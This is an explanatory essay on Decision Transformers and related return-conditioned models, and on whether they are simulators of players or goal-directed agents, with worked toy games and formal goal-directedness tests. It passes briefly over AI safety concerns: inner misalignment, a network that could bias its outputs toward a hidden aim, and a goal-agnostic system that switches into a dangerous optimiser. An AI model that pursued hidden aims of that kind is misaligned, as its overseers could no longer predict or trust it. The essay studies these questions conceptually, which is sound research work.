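# Return-conditioned sequence models: simulators of behaviour or goal-directed agents?

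## What is a return-conditioned sequence model?

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns to act, in a video game or a control task, by predicting each move in records of earlier play. At each step in training, the network receives the play so far and the total reward that the player went on to collect. When the trained network plays, that total does not exist yet, so a user supplies a number in its place. The network tends to play well if the number is high and poorly if it is low. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

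### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems use rewards to learn how to act well. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the picture on a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot. The system takes an action, and the environment produces a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Textbooks call the system that follows the policy an agent, whether or not it has goals.

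One complete run, from the opening state to the end of the game or task, is an episode. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode, and its return is the sum of those rewards. The return-to-go is the reward still to come from a given step. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return-to-go at that step is

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

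Reinforcement learning usually aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Most familiar methods do this by trying actions, using the resulting rewards to update the policy, and then acting with the updated policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the setting of the Decision Transformer, the learner has only a fixed dataset of trajectories. Another policy or mixture of policies, called the behaviour policy, generated them beforehand. The learner cannot find out what would have happened if the behaviour policy had acted differently.

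These datasets often mix good and bad performance. For their Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 of the 50 million transitions that another system went through while learning the games. One type of simulated-robot dataset in their tests combines a million steps from an expert policy with a million from a policy that scores about a third as high.

### How the Decision Transformer works

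A transformer is the type of network behind large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Chen and colleagues kept the architecture of GPT, OpenAI's language model, almost unchanged and put trajectories where the text had been. Each time step contributes three tokens, always in the same order: return-to-go, state, action. A whole episode becomes

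$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T).$$

The order matters because the network computes its output at each position from that position and earlier ones only. It predicts action $a_t$ at the position of state $s_t$, so it can use the current return-to-go, the current state and the recent history, but not $a_t$ itself or anything later. The return-to-go is the only input that includes information from later steps, because it sums rewards that the player had yet to earn. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because they wanted actions to depend on a desired future, which past rewards don't specify.

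The network receives only the last $K$ steps, which make up $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for most of the simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for the Atari games. Their networks were far smaller than a modern language model, with three layers for the robots and six for Atari.

Training adjusts the weights so that the predicted actions match the recorded ones. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, define the loss, in slightly different symbols, as

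$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_T \mid x_T)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x_t$ for everything the network has to go on at step $t$ (the tokens of the earlier steps, the current return-to-go and the current state), and $p_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)$ for the probability it then gives to the recorded action. The average $\mathbb E$ runs over the trajectories in the dataset. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to what the player actually did. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, Chen and colleagues used the squared difference between predicted and recorded action. The loss covers actions alone. They also tried having the network predict states and returns-to-go, and found that it did not improve performance.

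No term in this loss rewards a high return. When a poor game contains a blunder, the blunder is the training target, so training raises its probability given the low return-to-go, just as it raises the probability of a good move given a high return-to-go.

Running the model takes a short program around the network:

1. The user chooses a target return, and the program enters it as the first return-to-go, together with the opening state.
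2. The network outputs an action.
3. The environment carries out the action and produces a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the current return-to-go, adds the result and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

Ordinary code outside the network does the subtraction in step 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a human operator doing it, which is a good way to picture the arrangement. The network itself does not track how much reward has been earned or how much remains. Its inputs include no reward tokens, so unless the score is visible in the state, a reward reaches it only as a drop in the next number it receives. Its weights also stay fixed during a run. When the model's behaviour shifts halfway through an episode because little reward is left to collect, the network is responding to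 a new input that the program calculated.

Researchers choose the target return partly by trial and error. Chen and colleagues set it near the highest return in the dataset for the games Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the highest return for Qbert and Seaquest. For most of the robots they used an expert's return, but for HalfCheetah, half of that worked better.

### One episode in numbers

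The table below uses an invented game that lasts five steps and pays zero, one or two coins at each. The left half shows a recorded episode from the training data. The right half shows a later run in which a user asked the trained model for 7 coins.

| Step | Recorded reward | Return-to-go in training | Return-to-go in the run | Reward in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
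| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The recorded player collected 4 coins. Whoever prepares the data adds up the coins from the last step back to the first, which gives 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The episode then provides five prediction problems. In the third, the network receives 4, $s_1$, $a_1$, 3, $s_2$, $a_2$, 3, $s_3$, and the correct answer is the player's actual action, $a_3$, even if it was clumsy.

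The run begins with the user's 7 as input. The network's first action earns 2 coins, so the program enters 5 next. The second action earns 1, so the program enters 4. The third earns nothing, so the number stays at 4. The episode ends with 6 coins collected, 1 short of the 7 requested. The network isn't penalised for the shortfall, and its weights don't change.

The two columns of returns-to-go occupy the same slot in the sequence. In training, each number is the return from the rest of the episode, calculated after the episode ended. In the run, it is the return requested for the rest of the episode, which the model may not be able to achieve.

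### Behaviour cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning

Without return-to-go tokens, a return-conditioned sequence model reduces to behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A cloned policy predicts the recorded action from the state or the history. If half the episodes come from an expert and half from a mediocre player, it reproduces that mixture, and the user cannot ask for only the expert's play. One remedy is to discard the poor episodes first. Chen and colleagues did this as a check on their own method, cloning only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data by return. Filtering fixes the quality of play before training, whereas the Decision Transformer trains on all the data and lets the user choose a target return afterwards.

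Ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward quite differently. Value-based methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. They commonly train it by making neighbouring estimates agree, so that

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a),$$

and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Because each estimate leans on another estimate, errors can spread, and choosing the maximum tends to pick out the actions whose values the function has overrated. Chen and colleagues suspect that their model escapes this trouble because it never optimises against a learned value function. Policy-gradient methods need no such function in principle. They shift the weights directly in whatever direction raises the expected return, so that actions with better consequences become more probable.

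Value-based and policy-gradient methods both train the policy to get more reward. Decision Transformer training does not, and any preference for a high return comes from the target return the user sets. Descriptions of the method are sometimes imprecise about this. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), for example, describes the model as predicting actions that maximise cumulative return. That describes, at best, what happens when the user sets a very high target.

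### Where the idea came from

The idea is two years older than the Decision Transformer. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed using rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, with commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience is an example of how to obey the command it fulfilled, even if by accident. Schmidhuber also described a variant with an extra input that changes the command from "this much" to "more than this much". The Decision Transformer has no such input, and the number in its training data is always the exact amount of reward obtained.

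Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. What they wanted the network to learn is easiest to see where a table would do. To find the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, given a desired return $d^r$ over the next $d^h$ steps, collect every recorded segment that starts in $s$, lasts $d^h$ steps and earns exactly $d^r$, and then count how many of them began with $a$:

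$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)} .$$

In their toy example, a command to get a return of 1 in one step selects an action with a reward of 1. A command to get the same return in two steps selects a different action, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of -1. A network replaces the table because most combinations of state, return and horizon never occur in the data. Their algorithm already included the run-time loop, which subtracts each reward from the desired return and one step from the horizon.

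In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently proposed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They observed that actions from a mediocre episode are good training data for a mediocre policy, provided the policy receives the quality as an input. Their return-conditioned version draws one target at the start of an episode and holds it constant, which shows that the subtraction is a design choice. Both 2019 methods used the model to collect new data during training. Chen and colleagues instead used fixed datasets, and added the transformer with its window of past steps.

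### The family in 2025 and 2026

Some current uses are commercial. Software that bids for online advertising space learns from logs of past auctions, and *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) reports results from the live deployment of a bidding system built on the Decision Transformer. *TUGB* (2026) continues this line of work, with safeguards for when the model's predictions are unreliable.

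Robotics researchers use closely related methods. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model to fold laundry and make espresso by conditioning it on advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For *π0.7* (2026), human annotators scored the quality of recorded episodes, including failures, from 1 to 5. The model was conditioned on these scores, and the operator asks for high quality at run time.

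Much of the academic work tries to repair or replace parts of the original design. *Decision Titan* (2026) gives the model a longer memory. Ni and colleagues replace the return-to-go with a learned prediction of the future, because very different futures can have the same return.

### One network, many qualities of play

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal Decision Transformer as a family of policies, one for each target return. Trained models can come fairly close to this ideal. Srivastava and colleagues asked a single agent, trained to land a simulated spacecraft, for a range of returns, and the returns it obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with those requested. Chen and colleagues also found a high correlation on every task where they varied the target.

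So the network that collects 6 coins when the user asks for 7 may collect 2 when the user asks for 2, passing up coins it would have taken in the first run. The weights, the game and the opening state are the same in both runs, and only the requested number of coins differs. We can't determine from the training loss alone whether that number selects a player for the network to imitate or sets a goal for it to reach.

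## Why do some call it a simulator and others an agent?

People who call a return-conditioned model a simulator and people who call it an agent mostly agree about how the training works, but they disagree about what it produces.

### The case for "simulator"

The term "simulator" comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay on language models by janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus thought that GPT didn't fit the usual picture of an AI agent, in which the trained system is itself the thing with goals. Depending on the prompt, GPT can produce a character who plots a crime or one with the opposite aims, and it continues either text equally readily. janus therefore distinguished the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear when someone repeatedly samples from the network's predictions and feeds the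 results back in. Similarly, the laws of physics govern every movement of a fox chasing a hare, but the goal of catching it is the fox's.

The same division works for the Decision Transformer, except that the model simulates only a player. GPT predicts all of its text, so it produces the setting along with the characters. The Decision Transformer predicts only actions, and the game supplies each new state.

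Two of janus's reasons for not using the word "agent" also apply to return-conditioned models. The first is that the same weights can serve incompatible goals. A good predictor can reproduce players with any objective and any level of skill, within the limits of its own ability. A network that passes up coins when its input is 2 doesn't seem to want coins. This is a good argument against the claim that the network wants reward whatever its input, but it leaves open whether the network pursues whichever number it receives, as a taxi driver heads for whichever address the passenger gives.

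The other reason is that during GPT's training, a prediction has no effect on the text that comes next, so the network has no incentive to make its future predictions easier or to keep itself running. The same is true of a Decision Transformer trained offline, because the recorded games are fixed and its predicted actions never reach the environment during training. The argument is weaker for the 2019 methods of Srivastava and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues, in which an action could affect the data the network later learned from.

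Both reasons depend on a condition in the Conjecture essay, which calls GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning to the extent that the trained network carries out the prediction task and has acquired no other aim. Measuring the loss cannot confirm this, because two networks that give the same probabilities on the training data have the same loss, whatever they compute internally. The word "simulator" is ambiguous for a similar reason. It can mean that running the network produces simulated behaviour, which is hard to dispute. It can also mean that the network internally steps through a model of the recorded player, which requires separate evidence about its mechanism.

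Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, applied janus's idea to models trained on trajectories. DeepMind had presented Gato, its multi-task sequence model, as "A Generalist Agent". Bloom argued that Gato is an agent only if GPT-4 is one, and called it a "Generalist Agent Simulator". Bloom's example is a small Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a single grid-world agent that acted more randomly in some episodes than in others. The return-to-go steers the model towards successful or unsuccessful play.

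Bloom considers the recorded agent goal-directed, because it must find out which object the instruction names and then go to it. A network that reproduces this behaviour in full has to use the instruction too. Calling the network a simulator doesn't settle whether this gives it some of the recorded agent's goal-directedness.

### The case for "agent"

The agent view grew out of an older dispute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that people should by default picture advanced AI as a tool (quoted in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*). Such a tool answers questions or makes predictions, and humans decide what to do with the results. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that use reinforcement learning and act on their own.

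That argument is about which systems will win out, and it doesn't settle what any particular predictor is. The Decision Transformer is relevant because it shows how little separates a tool from an agent. Training teaches the network to predict, which is a tool's job. A few lines of code then give it a high target return and carry out the actions it outputs, and the resulting system plays the game with no human approving its moves. If an agent is anything that acts in an environment towards a result somebody specified, the running system qualifies.

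This definition is easy to meet, though. A player piano meets it, because it acts on its surroundings and plays a different tune when given a different paper roll. *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes systems that represent a desired state and plan a route to it from systems whose learned habits merely bring the environment to that state. A Decision Transformer's returns follow its targets, which is some evidence that it is at least the second kind of system. It is much harder to establish whether it represents a desired state and plans a route to it.

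A better argument for the agent view starts from the fact that some of the recorded players were trying to win. In unfamiliar positions, the network can't rely on having seen their exact moves before, so it will predict them better if it works out, as they did, which moves lead to a win. Fitting the data should therefore produce some goal-directed computation, though less than training on the network's own results would, because the prediction loss rewards assigning probability to everything players might do, including blunders. On this view, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and an offline model has a modest amount. The amount will depend on the game, since a network can predict experts without looking ahead if good moves are recognisable from the screen.

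Some people see a model outperforming the players it learned from as a sign of agency, assuming that a copy can't beat the original. A comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* calls this assumption a common mistake about imitation learning, and about the Decision Transformer in particular, because even experts make occasional errors. If five experts each make an error at a different point, the most common move at every point is still the right one, and a model that always plays it will beat all five. janus agrees that a simulator can surpass its sources, but overstates the case by saying the Decision Transformer reached leading results after training on random trajectories, since the data in Chen and colleagues' main comparisons included plenty of competent play.

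### Conditioning on success is different from pursuing it

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a perfect predictor and a perfect reward maximiser choose differently. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds always gives a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart gives a reward of 1 half the time, and every other sequence gives nothing. The best plan is to pick three diamonds.

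Suppose the training data contains 800 games by players who chose at random. About 400 start with a heart, and 200 of those pay. The other 400 start with a diamond, but only 100 continue with two more diamonds and pay. So of the 300 successful games, 200 start with a heart. A model that predicts these data perfectly, given that the game will succeed, starts with a heart two times in three:

$$P(\heartsuit \mid \text{success}) = \frac{200}{300} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

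This is odd because the model would have finished the diamond sequence without fail. Every successful game that starts with a diamond contains two more, so a model conditioned on success keeps picking diamonds once it has opened with one. Its opening move reflects how the random players would have finished the game rather than how the model itself would. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

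The conditioned model succeeds in two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players, while playing three diamonds always succeeds. In this game, a system that pursued success and could foresee its own play would never open with a heart, so the choice between "simulator" and "agent" is partly a question about behaviour.

### Positions in between

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner (2023) prefers to call a trained system a "policy", a word that implies nothing about goals. He points out that researchers were already calling policies "agents" by 1995, well before deep learning, so the label wasn't based on findings about how modern networks work. He accepts that it may still fit some of them. His warning about reinforcement learning applies even more strongly to the Decision Transformer, which shares that field's tasks and vocabulary but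 has the training loss of a language model. The word "simulator" calls for similar care, because janus arrived at it through long experience with GPT's outputs, not by examining the model's internals.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* applies the agent description to a sequence of actions and the simulator description to the network that produces it. The actions can be goal-seeking, as when a game character fetches a key to open a door, but it doesn't follow that the network values the open door. The essay also treats the Decision Transformer's return-to-go, in a game such as chess, as an implied skill level. The network can play at any level it saw in training, and somewhat beyond.

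This position offers a way to detect goal-seeking in the network itself. An ideal predictor's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A network that chose outputs to serve some further purpose would have to shift some of those probabilities, so a systematic bias would be a sign of goal-seeking. But poor training also causes bias, and when the target is higher than any recorded return, there are no frequencies to compare with.

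Treating a return as a "skill level" is also only approximate, because a return measures the outcome of one episode, and weak players sometimes get lucky. In Bloom's data, the more random version of the agent occasionally succeeded, so a high return was imperfect evidence of which version was acting.

Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, questions the contrast between predicting and having a goal. Theorists often represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible state of the world. Ngo instead proposes goal-models, which are models of the world as the agent wants it to be. An architect can keep working towards a particular cathedral they have in mind, even though they may be unable to score all the alternatives. Ngo draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as generative models, with beliefs mainly predicting observations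 and goals mainly "predicting" actions.

If that is right, we can't deny that a network has goals just because it only predicts actions. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* suggests decision transformers as a toy model of the idea and lists some of their peculiarities: they have no utility function, their beliefs never update, and they don't reliably choose the action most likely to produce the outcome they are conditioned on.

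Ngo calls the proposal fairly inchoate, and it may be too broad. A network that forecast a burglar's movements for the police would contain a generative model of purposeful action, but few people would say that it wanted to commit burglary. The Decision Transformer differs in that a program carries out its forecasts. So it looks like an agent partly because of how people use it.

### What exactly would have the goal?

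The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three things that might have a goal: the network alone, the network running with a fixed target, and the player it imitates.

Until someone supplies a target return, the network is only a set of weights. It would have a goal only if it favoured certain outcomes whatever the input. porby (2023), in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, uses the term "goal agnostic" for systems that lack such unconditional preferences. To show that lacking them doesn't make a system safe, porby imagines a switch between two programs, one that does nothing and one that seeks the worst possible outcomes. The combined system has no unconditional preferences, but it is still disastrous when the switch selects the second program. porby's definition therefore also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour almost never be a dangerous optimiser.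 porby thinks large language models come close to meeting this requirement because their training data is so varied.

A Decision Transformer trained on one game has far less variety to draw on. If every recorded player was excellent, the network may play to win whatever return the user enters, because the data contains almost no weaker play to imitate. A preference that appears for every available input is hard to tell from an unconditional one. porby considers a similar case, a predictor trained only on another model's strong chess moves. porby thinks such a system has more room for unconditional preferences, but still expects it to imitate and not to maximise.

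The agent view most naturally applies to the whole running system, which consists of the network, the target the user sets, and the program that subtracts rewards from that target. This system responds to how much reward is left to collect, much as a thermostat responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set temperature. If having a goal involves keeping track of progress towards it, the whole system has the goal and the weights alone do not, since the subtraction happens outside them.

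The last candidate is the player that the network imitates. porby says that when a predictor is conditioned to play strong chess, the conditioned player has preferences about the board, but the underlying model does not. For a Decision Transformer, it can be hard to say who this player is. There may be nobody in the data who earned the requested return, in which case the player is a composite or an extrapolation. The requested return also changes during the episode. In the coin game it went 7, 5, 4, 4, 2, and each new value could select a somewhat different player. Only the recent history in the network's context window keeps the behaviour consistent between steps.

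porby argues that the distinction matters even when the moves are the same, because systems can match on one task and differ widely on other inputs. Knowing the source of a behaviour therefore helps to predict what happens elsewhere. This also suggests making the dispute testable by asking what each view predicts in unusual conditions.

### Three readings of the number

The imitation hypothesis is that the model reproduces how players of a given quality behave. On this view, the return it is conditioned on is evidence about who is playing and how the episode went, and any goal belongs to the imitated player.

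According to the target reading, the model chooses actions that bring its total return as close as possible, on average, to the requested return. This reading attributes the goal to the network running with a fixed target.

According to the reward reading, the network itself has the goal of getting as much reward as it can. In the strong form of this reading, it pursues that goal whatever return is requested. The correlation between requested and obtained returns, described in the previous section, counts against the strong form. In a weaker form, the model pursues maximum reward only when the target is high.

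These hypotheses often imply the same behaviour under ordinary conditions. In a game without luck, a perfect imitator copies episodes that ended with the requested total, so it ends with that total too, as a target-seeker would. If the user requests the highest possible total, a reward-seeker would also reach it.

All three can differ when payoffs depend on luck. In a game with one move and three buttons, red always pays 5 coins. Green and blue each have a 50% chance of paying nothing; otherwise, green pays 5 and blue pays 20. Of 100 recorded players, 80 pressed green, 10 red and 10 blue. The user asks the model for 5 coins.

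About 50 of the recorded players ended with exactly 5 coins, roughly 40 by pressing green and 10 by pressing red. An imitator therefore presses green four times in five. A target-seeker presses red, which always gives 5 coins. A reward-seeker presses blue, which gives 10 on average.

The table gives the predictions for this condition and three others. The predictions assume that the model is good at whatever it does, since an incompetent target-seeker could easily be mistaken for an imitator of weak players.

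| Condition | Imitation reading | Target reading | Reward reading (strong form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend on luck | Repeats what players with the requested return did, including those who were merely lucky | Chooses the action whose return is closest to the request on average | Chooses the action with the highest average return |
| The target is low | Plays as low-scoring players did, with their typical mistakes | Reaches the low number by any effective route, such as playing well and then stopping | Plays as well as it can |
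| The target exceeds anything in the data | Plays like the best recorded players or slightly better, or becomes erratic because no record fits | Gets as close as it can, which means collecting as much reward as possible | Collects as much reward as possible |
| An unexpected gain lowers the return-to-go | Plays like someone with little left to earn, although earlier good moves may keep the play strong | Eases off and finishes on the original total | Keeps collecting |

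When the target is out of reach, the target and reward readings coincide for a simple reason. Suppose a user asks for 12 coins in a game that pays at most 10. If $R$ is the return, the average distance from the request is

$$\mathbb E\,|12 - R| = 12 - \mathbb E[R],$$

so the smallest distance goes with the highest average return. Very high targets, such as those Chen and colleagues used for Qbert and Seaquest, therefore can't show whether a model pursues the number or the reward. A moderately high target is more informative, because a target-seeker will stop when it gets there and a reward-seeker will carry on.

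The imitation and target readings are difficult to tell apart after an unexpected gain. Suppose the model still has 5 coins to collect when the game gives it 4 for free, and the program lowers the number to 1. A target-seeker would take one more coin and leave the rest. An imitator would copy recorded players who earned one coin from a similar position, so it may finish with the same total. They could still play differently, with the target-seeker deliberately holding back while the imitator tries clumsily to get more. The clearest test would be a position from which every recorded player went on to earn at least 3 coins. The imitator would have nobody to copy, while a target-seeker would still take exactly one more coin.

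## What would it take for such a model to count as goal-directed?

The answer depends on what "goal-directed" means, which researchers haven't agreed on. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that even "agent" still lacks a standard definition, and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties when they define it. But a few proposals are precise enough to apply to a return-conditioned model, and they all build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

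A perfect imitator of the training data and a perfect target-seeker can make exactly the same moves. In one very small game, the player chooses low, middle or high once and receives 0, 1 or 2 coins respectively, with no luck involved. The training data come from players who moved at random, so each move makes up a third of the records. Every record with a return of 1 contains the middle move, so a model that fits the data perfectly always plays middle when the target return is 1. For the same reason, it plays low for a target of 0 and high for a target of 2. A perfect target-seeker would also make these moves, because only one move achieves each target.

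### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that we can predict the same system in different ways. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

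*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with three cases. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the claim that it wants to reach the ground, which leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

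A Decision Transformer resembles that policy network. Its play is hard to predict from its weights, but wherever the model is well calibrated, we can predict that it will finish with about the number the user entered. The intentional stance therefore seems to justify attributing a goal to it. But we can also predict that it will play like the people who finished with that number. This description is just as short, and in the three-move game just as accurate, but it attributes no goal to the model. By Dennett's criterion, we should prefer useful descriptions, but it gives no way to choose between two that are equally useful.

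### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a utility function that its actions serve. An observer draws up a family of device hypotheses and a family of agent hypotheses, gives each hypothesis a prior weight, and works out how probable each family makes the observed behaviour. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are those two probabilities, and the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

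$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. Under their device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of cell straight ahead, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. Under their agent hypotheses, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles, the device family predicted its moves far better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was roughly 900 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The triangle didn't have to move efficiently to count as an agent. Its route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and still favoured the agent family.

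In one of their trajectories, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back to another. Agent hypotheses with a fixed goal explained this path worse than device hypotheses did, but agent hypotheses that allowed the goal to change explained it much better than either. Similarly, a return-conditioned model that receives a target of 2 in one episode and 7 in the next would look erratic to an observer who considers only fixed goals, but consistent to one who includes the requested return in the goal.

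The three-move game also shows how much depends on the observer's list. Suppose the observer sees one move for each of the three targets. There are 27 rules for assigning a move to each target, and if they all have equal weight, the device family gives the model's behaviour a probability of 1/27. Suppose the agent family has three equally weighted goals: match the target, collect as many coins as possible, or collect as few as possible. Only the goal of matching the target fits, so this family gives the behaviour a probability of 1/3. The probability that the model is an agent is then

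$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/27} = 0.9.$$

Suppose the observer adds one more device, "repeat what recorded players with this return did", and gives it half the weight of the device family. It also fits perfectly, so the family's probability rises from 1/27 to about 0.52 and the probability that the model is an agent falls to 0.39, even though the model hasn't changed. Watching more episodes wouldn't help the observer choose between the two surviving explanations, because both predict every move with certainty.

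Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, calling their probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's background knowledge. But someone who knows how a Decision Transformer works will give the imitation hypothesis a large weight, while someone who has only seen it play probably won't think of it. Their calculation makes this disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it.

### Would the system act differently in a different world?

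Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observing what a system actually does isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A method that looks only at behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent, because its "behaviour" is optimal for stopping the water. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

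They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To test for this, experimenters change what the actions do, let the system learn this, and see whether its policy changes. In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It usually ends up on the side it chooses, and the cheese is usually on the right, so it chooses right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will choose left. If they also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides to the opposite side, it will choose right again.

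Whether a learned system passes this test depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the learned policy, because its weights no longer change.

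We can run the test on the three-move game by swapping two of the payoffs, so that low now pays 2 coins and high pays nothing. Given a target of 2, the trained model still plays high and gets nothing. If we then retrain it on records of random players playing the new game, all the records with a return of 2 contain the low move, so the retrained model plays low and gets 2 coins. The frozen network fails the test, but the larger system that includes retraining passes, so the verdict depends on whether retraining counts as the system adapting.

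For a Decision Transformer trained offline, the larger system that adapts to new payoffs has to include whoever collects the data, as well as the training code. Retraining the network on the old records produces the same model, because those records don't reflect the new payoffs. Somebody has to play the altered game and record what happens. The 2019 methods of Srivastava and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues collected new data during training, so their training loops could adapt without such help.

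Retraining can adapt a return-conditioned model to new payoffs even when the recorded players don't adapt. The players in this example move at random before and after the swap, so a behaviour-cloned model would also move at random, whether it was trained on the old records or the new ones. The return-conditioned model changes because the same moves now have different returns attached to them. Its adaptation comes from labelling each record with its outcome and then conditioning on the outcome, which doesn't require any of the players to have a goal. When the players are experts who learn the new payoffs, retraining may only pass on their adaptation.

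To make sure that a system adapts because of its effects, Kenton and colleagues also require the adaptation to disappear when the system's actions no longer affect anything downstream. The retrained system meets this condition too. Suppose a weighted coin toss decides whether the player receives 1 or 2 coins, whatever the move. Random players' records will then contain every move equally often at each return, so a model trained on them will move at random for either target. Changing the weighting will not change its policy.

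The test is less helpful for deciding what the goal is. Kenton and colleagues point out that their labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the true utility is missing from the model, the method labels the variables that directly determine it as utilities instead. An analyst who records only moves and coins would therefore label the coins as the utility, whether the system was trying to get exactly 1 coin or as many as possible. To represent the goal of hitting a target, the analyst has to include the target and a variable for how far the return is from it.

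A network can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen. In a one-move game, it gets no evidence that the payoffs have changed, but in a longer game the return-to-go provides some. If a move that used to pay 2 coins now pays nothing, the next return-to-go is 2 higher than it would have been. A network trained on many versions of a game with different payoffs might learn to infer from its recent inputs which version it is playing, and change its moves accordingly. There would be a much stronger case for calling that network an agent in its own right.

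### A score relative to a named goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, were inspired by this work but saw two problems with it. Someone must decide which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and that choice can change the verdict on the same causal model. The verdict is also only a yes or a no. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a numerical measure of how well the hypothesis "this policy is optimising utility function $U$" predicts the policy's actions.

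The hypothesis needs to cover incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of expected utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Maximising randomness, or entropy, keeps the hypothesis from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

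$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb E[U \mid a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb E[U \mid a']}},$$

where $\mathbb E[U \mid a]$ is the expected utility of action $a$. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes over. In a game with many steps, a value that also accounts for the later moves replaces the expected utility of the single action.

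The score of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

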